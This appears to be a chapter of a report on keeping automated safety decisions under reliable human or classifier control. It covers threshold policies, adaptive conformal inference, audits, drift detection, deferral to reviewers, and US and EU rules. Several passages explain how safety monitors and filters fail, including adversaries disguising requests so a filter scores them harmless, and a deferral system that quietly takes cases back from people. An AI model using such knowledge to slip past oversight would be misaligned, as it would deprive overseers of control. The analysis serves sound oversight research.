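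The share of decisions under trusted control falls from 37.5% to 5% if only people count as trusted, but rises to 77% if the classifier counts too. The catch rate rises in both of the bottom rows, even where people judge a given action better than the classifier does, because the classifier checks many more actions. This higher catch rate is the best argument for auto mode, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic's figure of 13.6%.

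However, the people with the most to gain are those who used bypass mode, because they had no check before. Someone who read every prompt and knew the project well may now get a worse check. The new default applies automatically to people who had never chosen a mode, most of whom were presumably still approving commands by hand. People who had chosen bypass mode as their default get at most a one-time offer to switch, so the change may help them least.

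## Statistical methods for holding a guarantee while traffic changes

Anthropic measured its classifier's catch rate on one set of dangerous commands, and the rate may be different next year. An operator that wants to promise a level of safety as traffic changes has to choose whether to hold the threshold, the diverted share or the error rate constant. These choices lead to very different results.

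### Three policies on the same traffic

Suppose a classifier scores every request. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 3.57, both with a standard deviation of 1. At release, 1% of requests are harmful, and the operator flags every score above 2.29. This catches 90% of the harmful requests and flags 2% of all traffic. The operator can then follow one of these policies:

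- fixed threshold: keep flagging scores above 2.29
- fixed share: always flag the highest-scoring 2% of requests
- fixed error rate: move the threshold so that missed harm stays at 0.1% of traffic

The table shows the results as shares of all traffic. When adversaries disguise their requests, the centre of the harmful scores falls to 2.29. When harmless requests look more suspicious, the centre of their scores rises to 0.4.

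| Change since release | Fixed threshold: flagged | Fixed threshold: missed harm | Fixed share: missed harm | Fixed error rate: flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 2.0% |
| Harmful requests triple | 3.8% | 0.30% | 1.07% | 6.9% |
| Adversaries disguise their requests | 1.6% | 0.50% | 0.46% | 16.5% |
| Harmless requests look more suspicious | 3.8% | 0.10% | 0.18% | 3.8% |

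The fixed share does worst when harmful requests triple, and a better classifier could hardly help. If 3% of requests are harmful and the operator diverts 2%, at least a third of the harmful requests get through, even if the classifier ranks all of them above every harmless one. Sending the riskiest 2% to a person therefore limits the reviewers' workload but guarantees little about safety.

Holding the error rate fixed keeps missed harm at 0.1%, but the operator may have to divert eight times as many requests as at release, and must know the error rate, which requires labeled data. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which applies this kind of control to AI agents, notes that sending every case to a person may be safe but isn't useful. Its method first enforces the risk limit, then picks a setting that keeps interventions low. A system that refuses everything meets any error limit, so *Conformal Selective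 Acting* (2026) requires a method to release some outputs as well as stay within its limit.

A fixed threshold also has a guarantee, but a weak one. According to *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), if the error rate was at most 1% on the old traffic, then on the new traffic it is at most 1% plus the total variation distance between the two. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new traffic. If entirely new kinds of requests replace a tenth of the traffic, the limit rises to 11%.

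That is the worst case, but real losses can be large. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that lets a model act on a user's request only when the model seems reliable. When requests outside the model's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the old threshold's precision (the fraction of accepted requests that the model got right) fell to 75%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix restored precision to 93.5%, but the gate then accepted only 45.5% of requests.

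### Prediction sets and adaptive conformal inference

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the best-known method for holding an error rate at a target. The method makes no assumptions about how the traffic changes.

With this method, the system gives a set of labels, called a prediction set, that should include the correct one. In moderation, the labels might be "harmless" and "harmful". If the set contains only "harmless", the operator lets the request through, and if it contains only "harmful", the operator blocks it. If it contains both, a person decides.

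Ordinary conformal prediction builds these sets as follows, here for a target error rate of 1%:

1. Choose a score for how badly a label fits a case, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gives it.
2. Calculate the score of the correct label for 999 past cases.
3. Take the 990th smallest of these scores as the cutoff.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score is at or below the cutoff.

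If the new case comes from the same traffic as the old ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of being within the cutoff. This argument fails once the traffic changes.

Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed 1% with a number a(t) that changes after every decision:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (a − err(t))

Here a is the target error rate, g is the step size, and err(t) is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 if it didn't. A lower a(t) raises the cutoff, so the sets get larger and more cases go to a person.

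With a = a(1) = 0.01 and g = 0.005, the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, a correct set raises a(t) by 0.00005 and a miss lowers it by 0.00495, so 99 correct sets cancel one miss. Three misses in quick succession push a(t) below zero. The sets then contain every label and can't miss, so a person has to decide roughly the next 97 cases.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T decisions,

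a(T+1) = a(1) + g × (T × a − number of errors)

Below zero the sets can't miss, and above 1 they are empty and always miss, so a(t) always stays between −g and 1 + g. Rearranging gives

gap between average error and target ≤ (max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (Tg)

With the numbers above, the gap is at most about 0.02 after 10,000 decisions and 0.002 after 100,000. Nearly all of that allowance is for making too few errors. Because a(t) can't fall below −g, the error rate can exceed the target of 0.01 by at most (a(1) + g) / (Tg). After 10,000 decisions, that is 0.0003, or 3 errors more than the 100 that the target allows.

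Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, with a target of 90% correct sets. They show results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the ordinary sets stopped covering the actual volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive sets were correct about 90% of the time in every two-year window, within the range that chance alone would produce.

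### What the average leaves out

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream. The guarantee does not ensure safety in any given week. If 10,000 easy decisions pass without an error, a(t) rises to 0.51 and the sets become far less cautious. An attack could then cause up to 113 errors in the next week's 1,000 decisions, an error rate of 11%, while the average since the start would still be about 1%.

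Another problem is that when harm is rare, an operator can meet its error target without catching any of it. If 0.5% of requests are harmful, letting everything through gives an error rate of 0.5%, well within a 1% target. To limit the miss rate, the operator has to run the update on harmful cases alone. T then counts only harmful cases with known labels, so at ten a day, reaching 10,000 takes almost three years.

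The update also needs labels to arrive quickly. A stock's volatility is known the next day, but cardholders may dispute a payment weeks later. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that late labels add at most (d + 1) / T to the gap, where d is the longest delay, counted in decisions. With steady traffic and a one-week delay, this limit falls to one percentage point only after 700 days. Late labels also describe old traffic, and *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that what matters is whether they are still informative when they arrive.

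Some labels never arrive because operators lack the resources to follow up on every case. Wang and Simeone's method follows a random selection of cases and weights each label by 1 divided by its chance of being collected. If the operator can follow K cases at a time, the gap shrinks in proportion to (d/T)^(K/(K+1)). Ignoring constant factors, when T is 10,000 times the delay d, the gap is about 1% for K = 1 and only 0.1% for K = 3, compared with 0.01% for unlimited follow-up.

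However, the weights make the threshold fluctuate more. If an operator labels one unflagged request in a hundred, each miss it finds counts as a hundred. At g = 0.005, a single miss would move a(t) by about 0.5. The operator therefore has to use a much smaller step, which makes the method slower to react to real changes.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that most research on these online methods assumes every label is observed. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) proves that the same kind of update can meet its target when outcomes are observed only for the options the system selected. In that problem, the selected options reveal whether the system succeeded. A moderation team that labels only flagged requests has less information, because it never learns which unflagged requests should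 have been flagged.

### Guarantees for separate groups

An overall error rate of 1% could mean a rate of 20% in a group that makes up 5% of traffic. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* therefore sets a separate threshold for each group, which takes more labels.

Priye and colleagues calculate how many labelled cases an operator needs to certify an error rate. Suppose the operator wants to certify that at most 10% of accepted cases are wrong, with at most a 5% chance that any certificate is false and an 80% chance of obtaining each certificate. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 labelled cases, while fifty groups need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9%, fifty groups need 13,407 each, or about 670,000 in total. Certifying a system that only just meets its target therefore takes far more labelled cases.

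Merging groups reduces the number of labels needed, but the merged groups may have no clear meaning. In one of Priye and colleagues' experiments, forbidding merges across meaningful categories reduced the share of traffic with a certificate by 17 to 25 percentage points. They recommend not merging groups when the law or fairness requires separate guarantees.

### Random audits of unflagged traffic

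The most direct way to measure missed harm is to audit a random sample of unflagged requests. If reviewers find no harm in n requests, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n, because if the true rate is p, the chance of drawing n harmless requests is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

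Finding no harm in 3,000 random requests therefore gives an upper limit of 0.1%, but this can be a weak guarantee. Suppose a service gets a million requests a day and flags 2% of them, including 900 harmful ones. A rate of 0.1% among the rest would mean missing 980 harmful ones a day, so the audit shows only that the service catches at least 48% of harmful requests. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drugs, that finding no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

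Raising the lower limit to 90% would take an audit of 30,000 requests that finds no harmful ones. If the true catch rate were 90%, an audit of that size would find none only about 5% of the time. An operator that wants to demonstrate 90% therefore needs either a classifier that catches more than 90% or a larger audit.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of harmful requests, the upper limit from a clean audit of 3,000 rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Mistaking harmless content for harmful distorts the estimate more when harm is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes daily audits at Pinterest in which a language model labels the content. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model catches 90% of it but wrongly labels 0.1% of everything else, the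 measured rate is 0.19%, almost double the true rate.

The Rogan-Gladen formula can correct for this if the operator knows the labeller's error rates. Pinterest applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. But to show that its false positive rate is below 0.01%, a labeller must judge 30,000 harmless cases without a mistake, by the rule of three. When Pinterest's measured rate jumps, its staff therefore relabel the same sample and have experts check the posts that contribute most to the increase before they accept it as real.

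Weighted sampling finds more harm with the same number of reviews. Pinterest makes a post more likely to be sampled if it has more views or a higher risk score, then weights each post to correct for this. Every post has some chance of selection, so the estimate doesn't depend on the risk scores being right. If the scores get worse, the main effect is that the estimate becomes less precise.

Suppose 1,000 of a million unflagged requests are harmful, and 800 of those are among the 100,000 requests with the highest scores. The operator can review 3,000 requests.

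| | Drawn evenly | 1,200 from the high scores, 1,800 from the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests found, on average | 3 | 10 |
| Standard error of the estimated 1,000 | 577 | 408 |

The weighted audit is as precise as an even one twice its size, and it provides three times as many training examples. But each harmful request from the low-scoring group adds 500 to the estimate, so a single mistake by a reviewer there could raise it by half.

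Language models can also reduce human labelling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines labels from three cheap models with human labels for selected cases. Its method needed 616 human labels to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines to within about 5 percentage points, compared with 742 for the next best method. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the saving may differ for harms that occur once in a thousand cases.

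### Control charts and sequential tests

An operator needs a rule for when to act on a change in the rate an audit measures. Factories have long used control charts for this. Suppose a weekly audit of 3,000 unflagged requests normally finds 3 harmful ones. A standard chart sounds an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which here means 9 or more harmful requests. Chance alone would cause an alarm about once in five years. But if missed harm doubles, the alarm takes six or seven weeks on average to sound.

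In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive weeks:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's count − 4.5)

An alarm sounds when the total passes a chosen level. At 3 cases a week, the total keeps falling back to zero. At 6 a week, it grows by about 1.5 a week, so a lasting rise triggers the alarm even if no single week looks unusual. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as this kind of problem, and adds that after an alarm, an operator may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them on the new traffic.

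Applying an ordinary statistical test over and over causes false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, an operator has a 93% chance of at least one in a year, if the weeks are independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that an operator can check after every case:

1. Before release, use labelled cases to calculate an upper limit on the model's error rate.
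2. After release, keep calculating a lower limit on the average error rate so far, using a formula that holds at all times at once.
3. Sound an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus a tolerance.

If the true error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance of *ever* sounding an alarm stays below a level the operator chooses, such as 5%. The tolerance lets the test ignore harmless changes in traffic. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them sideways. Only the sideways move set off the alarm consistently, though it probably looks like the mildest change to a person. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog did so.

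The average error rate since release responds slowly to late changes. If a model errs on 1% of its first 100,000 decisions and 10% of later ones, the average takes about another 29,000 decisions to reach 3%. The operator can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm from any test. But this weakens the limit on false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the average wait for one is only guaranteed to be at least 100 steps, so each test has to be far stricter. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay before a true alarm shrinks as the rise in errors grows.

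Operators also change their models and thresholds, which would normally mean restarting the test. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) keeps a single limit on false alarms across any number of updates by allocating part of it to each attempt to certify a new version. In an experiment with the language model Qwen2.5 on exam questions, the monitor raised an alarm for every harmful change and none of the harmless ones.

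### The population stability index

Credit companies often use a simpler measure, the population stability index. It sorts cases into groups and compares each group's old share p with its new share q:

index = sum over groups of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a large one. These levels work badly for rare events. If the flagged share doubles from 2% to 4%, the index for flagged and unflagged cases is

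0.02 × ln(0.04 / 0.02) + (−0.02) × ln(0.96 / 0.98) = 0.014

This value is far below 0.1, which the index would reach only if the flagged share rose to about 8.6%. Yet with 100,000 cases a day, chance would almost never move a 2% share by more than about 0.15 percentage points. The index is 0.0006 for the earlier fall from 2.88% to 2.48%, which hid a fivefold rise in missed harm.

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites research showing that the right alarm level depends on the number of cases and groups. An operator with a lot of traffic should therefore calculate its own level. Doing so would reveal the doubling, but the flagged share is not a good measure of missed harm at any alarm level.

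### Monitoring with few labels or none

The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas needs true labels, though they can arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements a few true labels with many from another model. Suppose the labelling model finds errors in 4% of a large unlabelled sample. In a small sample that people also check, the model finds errors in 5% of cases and people find them in 6%. The combined estimate is 4% + (6% − 5%) = 5%. The small sample corrects for the labelling model's bias, so the combined estimate is unbiased.

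In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model answering questions, with 1 true label and 15 model-made labels per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The method combining both kinds of label raised the alarm at about step 500, a modest improvement on step 530 for true labels alone. Both alarms came more than 200 steps after the error rate passed the limit. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at step 450. These tests generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would have meant longer delays.

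Methods that use no new labels have to rely on assumptions instead. In the same study's image test, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method reacted at about step 760 and the method using only true labels at about step 800, but a monitor without labels never reacted.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains a second model to predict where the deployed model will make large errors, then tracks how often it predicts one. The method's limit on false alarms holds if the second model's false predictions of large errors don't become more common after release. In tests on US census data, models trained on one state in 2014 were used to predict incomes in other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful changes, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the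 average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful changes.

Missing half of the harmful changes may be acceptable for a lender that will eventually see who repays. It is more worrying for a safety filter, because adversaries look for requests that the filter will classify as harmless, and the second model may well classify them as harmless too.

Other methods assume a particular kind of change. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that only the base rate changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives a method that provably detects failing models, but only under assumptions about the change and the true labels. Priye and colleagues simulated changes in the correct answers alone, which cannot be detected from the inputs. When 2.5% of outcomes changed, their monitoring detected the change within 2,000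 test cases only 11.3% of the time.

Many operators watch the classifier's scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with those from a reference period. Its monitor calculated the fraction of scores below each value in both sets and measured the largest gap between the two fractions. In 800 runs with four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, it detected 86.8% of changes without a false alarm in a matching run of unchanged traffic. With windows of 100 scores, detection took about 40 requests on average.

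This is fast, but the test was easy. The reference traffic was harmless and most of the new traffic was harmful, so the monitor only had to detect a large increase in harmful prompts, not a drop in a classifier's accuracy. On more varied traffic, like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor. Adding a score monitor to random audits takes few extra resources, but it can't replace them.

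### When the reviewers change

The people who take over cases can be more reliable at some times than at others, which we have ignored so far. In one study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, the share of healthy patients whom they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. An operator could send the same share of cases to the same people all day and still see its error rate rise.

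Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, train a system to take such changes into account. It learns the usual pattern of a person's accuracy over a session and also watches whether the person's recent answers were right. When the person is accurate it passes on more cases, and when accuracy falls it keeps more for the model. They compared it with a standard system that ignores time:

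| Task | Standard system | System that follows the drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting images, accuracy with the annotator who gained most | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Hate speech, accuracy with a steadily tiring reviewer | 90.7% | 92.1% |

These tests used simulated people, and Mou and colleagues exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to compare. But the gains were similar when they replayed the real answers of three image annotators, though one gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the benefit came from the learned pattern. Withholding all feedback about recent answers made results in the image test at most 0.36 percentage points worse, as long as the person followed the usual pattern. Feedback helped more when the person departed from that pattern.

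With such a system, people would not handle the promised 10% of cases on some afternoons, although it makes fewer errors than a system that always meets that share. Mou and colleagues also warn that letting the model take over when it estimates that people are less reliable reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the estimate is wrong.

The system also can't detect that a tired person has recovered if it has stopped passing them cases. Mou and colleagues suggest passing on an occasional case to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and Mever, 2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the available experts also change and the system gets feedback only from the one it asked.

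## What regulators require after a system is in use

Audits and alarms help only if operators run them, and an operator that would rather not know the results can skip them. Suppose an organisation's staff now review 5% of a model's decisions, down from 20% a year earlier. US guidance for banks, the EU's AI Act and US rules for medical devices all deal with monitoring after a system is in use, but none generally forbids such a drop. A regulator would probably learn of it only after something had gone wrong.

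| | US bank guidance | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | US change control plans for devices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who measures | The bank | The maker and the organisation using the system | The maker |
| What regulators receive | No routine reports | Reports of risks and serious incidents | The plan, before approval |
| Fixed number for human review | None | Two people must confirm a remote biometric identification, with exceptions | None |
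| Does a fall in human review break a rule? | Not in itself | Only if the maker's instructions require that review | Not in itself |

### Banks and the override rate

In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models banks use, for example to decide who gets a loan. In its cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the regulators told banks to review each model at least once a year. Banks also had to monitor whether changes in products, clients or markets meant that a model needed adjusting, so a bank whose borrowers changed was supposed to check its model even if the model had stayed the same.

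The full guidance, which the OCC (2011) also published, covers overrides, where staff ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. Banks were supposed to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how well the overrides performed. The regulators thought a model probably needed revision if overrides consistently improved on it or if the override rate was high, though they didn't say what rate counted as high.

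The override rate is related to the share of decisions that people review:

overridden share of decisions = share reviewed × share of reviewed decisions that staff override

If staff review 20% of loan decisions and override 10% of those, they override 2% of all decisions. If they then review only 5% and still override 10% of those, the figure falls to 0.5%. A bank that followed the guidance would have recorded this fall, but would probably have taken it as good news, since the guidance treated only a high rate as a warning sign. The figure would also fall to 0.5% if staff still reviewed 20% of decisions but overrode only 2.5% of those, either because the model had improved or because staff had stopped paying attention.

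Tracking how overrides perform is only partly helpful. If a loan officer rejects someone the model approved, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid, which is known as the selective-labels problem. Tracking overrides also misses decisions that nobody reviewed, since those produce no overrides.

Historically, regulators worried about too much human intervention. The OCC (1997) warned that excessive overrides could undermine a credit scoring system. An undated answer on the trade site BankersOnline repeats a rumour that OCC examiners looked for possible discrimination when lenders overrode more than 10% of scores. The site noted that this figure wasn't in the written procedures, so it is weak evidence. If examiners used it, it was a maximum for overrides, whereas a quota for human review would be a minimum.

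On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still covers monitoring for changes in clients and markets, but it doesn't mention overrides or require an annual review. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They say they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it, although they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. They could therefore act on a fall in human review only if it made the bank unsafe or broke some other law.

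The guidance is also limited in scope. It covers traditional statistical models and excludes generative AI, AI agents and most simple rules. At a bank that screens card payments, it would cover the classifier that ranks the payments. If the bank replaced its investigators with a language model, the guidance wouldn't cover that model, and the bank would have to work out its own controls. The OCC wrote in April that the regulators would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Such a request can lead to new guidance but creates no duties itself.

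### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest operating rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. It distinguishes the provider, usually the company that makes the system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 of the Act mostly concerns design. It requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, according to the European Commission's online copy of the current text (*Article 14*). The provider must make it possible for them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

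People can keep the ability to override a system's decisions while checking a smaller share of them. Suppose an employer's two recruiters read all 200 applications that its software scores each month. Applications then rise to 10,000, and the recruiters still read 200, or 2%. They can still override any score. An authority could argue that two people can't effectively oversee 10,000 decisions, but Article 14 sets no numerical threshold.

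The provider's instructions can legally bind a deployer to keep a certain share of decisions under trusted control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions require a person to read every rejected application, an employer that reads 2% of them is breaking the law. But providers have a commercial reason to leave out such a requirement, because it makes their product more expensive to use. Deployers can also decide how to organise their own staff when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

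Article 14 sets a numerical requirement only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate.

Suppose a camera system checks 100,000 faces a day and reports 50 matches. People review only 0.05% of the faces but every match that leads to action, so the rule protects against false matches but not missed ones. If each of the two reviewers wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If the second reviewer copies the first, 20% do, which is why the requirement for separate checks matters.

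### What deployers and providers must monitor

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents immediately, though a fall in human review does not in itself count as one. Banks and other financial institutions subject to certain EU rules on internal controls meet the monitoring requirement by following those rules.

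Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months if they control them. Six months may be too short to reveal a gradual change. If staff reviewed 20% of decisions in the first year and 5% in the second, an investigator at the end of the second year may find only the last six months of logs, which would show a steady 5%. The logs also might not record human reviews. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies offer an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Better evidence would include the reviewer's name, the events that trigger an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

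Providers have a broader duty under the European Commission's *Article 72*. They must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including effective human oversight. The purpose, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, is to improve systems and correct problems in time.

The monitoring that Article 72 requires of providers is probably the EU AI Act's best chance of detecting a fall in human review. If a hiring system's workload grew too large for anyone to oversee, the provider should notice. But the deployer may be the only one who knows how many decisions its staff review, and under Article 72 deployers "may" provide data, with no list of figures they must send.

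The European Commission was going to impose a common template for providers' monitoring plans. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed the Commission's power to do so, to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. The template could include a field for the share of decisions that people review, but providers wouldn't have to use it.

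### The new dates and the exemption for existing systems

The Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates are now:

- December 2, 2027, for systems in a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. The original date was August 2, 2026.
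- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 72 can have little practical effect before those dates, because the postponement covers the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that providers are supposed to check compliance with. The postponement doesn't name Article 72 itself, which is in a different chapter of the Act.

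Even then, the Act will exempt many systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. Providers can also keep selling new copies of an existing system if its design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

This exemption doesn't account for how human review declines. An employer could buy hiring software in 2026 and let the share of applications that people read fall from 20% to 5% by 2029. More applicants or fewer recruiters would be enough to cause this. Because neither changes the software's design, the high-risk rules still wouldn't apply.

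The Omnibus creates one way to make a company's promise legally binding. The EU's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. If the Office investigates a company for a suspected breach of the Act, the company can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding. For example, a company could commit to having people review 10% of certain decisions. The Office can fine a company that breaks its commitments, impose daily penalties, and reopen the case if the facts change materially. But it can accept only commitments that address a suspected breach, so it can't make every public promise about safety binding.

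### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

US makers of medical devices often need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they make an important change to a product. This slows down makers who want to retrain AI software regularly. They can instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when they first apply to sell the device. If the FDA approves the plan, they can make those changes without another application, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains.

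The current recommendations are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. the method for developing, testing and introducing them
3. an assessment of their impact

The second part should also explain how the maker will monitor the updated device in real use. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance isn't legally enforceable. But *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) points out that an approved plan permits only the changes it covers, and that other changes can still require a new application.

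Suppose a plan lets the maker of a sepsis model retrain it every year on recent patients. Before release, each new version must catch at least 80% of sepsis cases in a test and wrongly flag at most 10% of patients without sepsis. If it passes, the maker can send it to hospitals; otherwise, they keep the old version. A version for children, whom the original approval didn't cover, would need a new application.

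In spring 2020, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 9% to 21% as the patients changed and the model stayed the same. If the model had had such a plan, the plan's tests wouldn't have run, because they apply only to new versions. Monitoring would have revealed the rise within weeks if the maker had agreed to count alerts. Even then, the plan would have allowed the maker to retrain the model but not required it to.

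The limits in the plan also wouldn't restrict the number of alerts. Suppose the model catches exactly 80% of cases and wrongly flags exactly 10% of other patients. If 7% of patients have sepsis, it flags

0.07 × 80% + 0.93 × 10% = 14.9%

If 15% of patients have sepsis, the model flags 20.5% of all patients. Nurses get over a third more alerts from the same number of patients, although the model is still within both limits.

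Makers must separately report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but this requirement doesn't cover a surge in alerts. A hospital can also change the share of AI decisions under trusted control without involving the maker, as the University of Michigan's hospital did when it switched the alerts off.

Still, under a change control plan, the maker proposes limits for a specific product and the regulator approves them in advance, which the other two sets of rules mostly don't provide for. A plan could require the maker to investigate within a week if alerts per patient rise by half. The FDA wouldn't need to find one limit that suits every device.

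### Whether to fix a number

The main argument against a quota for human review is that careless review can satisfy it. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Staff review a random 1,000, spend four minutes on each, and recognise 80% of the harmful ones, so they stop 8 harmful decisions a day. A new rule then requires them to review 2,000, but the company hires nobody. Staff now have two minutes per decision, recognise only 35% of the harmful ones, and stop 7 a day. The system is slightly less safe even though its screened share has doubled.

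A company could also meet the quota by giving reviewers the easiest decisions. Even when people look at every case, they may not stop much harm. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, every tester saw a dangerous command, but only 13.6% blocked it. A quota would also prevent a company from moving decisions to a classifier that catches more harm than people do.

The OCC gives a more general reason for flexibility: a practice that works for one bank may not suit another with different risks. A 10% quota could be excessive for a system that sorts invoices and far too low for one that allocates donor kidneys.

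But duties without numbers are hard to enforce. An authority that thinks an employer's oversight isn't "effective" has to argue about staffing, training and the design of the software. If the law required people to review 10% of decisions, the authority could count the reviews. If the law sets no number, a company can also cut human review gradually from 20% to 5% without any single step looking like a violation.

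The objection about careless review is a strong argument against a quota for the screened share, but a much weaker one against a minimum catch rate. A regulator could require operators to mix cases with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work and report what share of the harmful ones the reviewers catch. Reviewers who approved everything would score zero, however many cases they opened. With 300 harmful test cases a quarter, an operator could measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 5 percentage points. The operator would still have to report the screened share, because even excellent reviewers can't stop much harm if they see only 1% of decisions.

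Such a rule would need common definitions, because companies can easily describe similar decisions in different ways, as platforms' reports under the Digital Services Act show. The regulator or an outside tester should also supply the test cases, because an operator that writes its own could make them easy. The cases should be replaced often, since old ones won't show whether reviewers recognise new kinds of harm.
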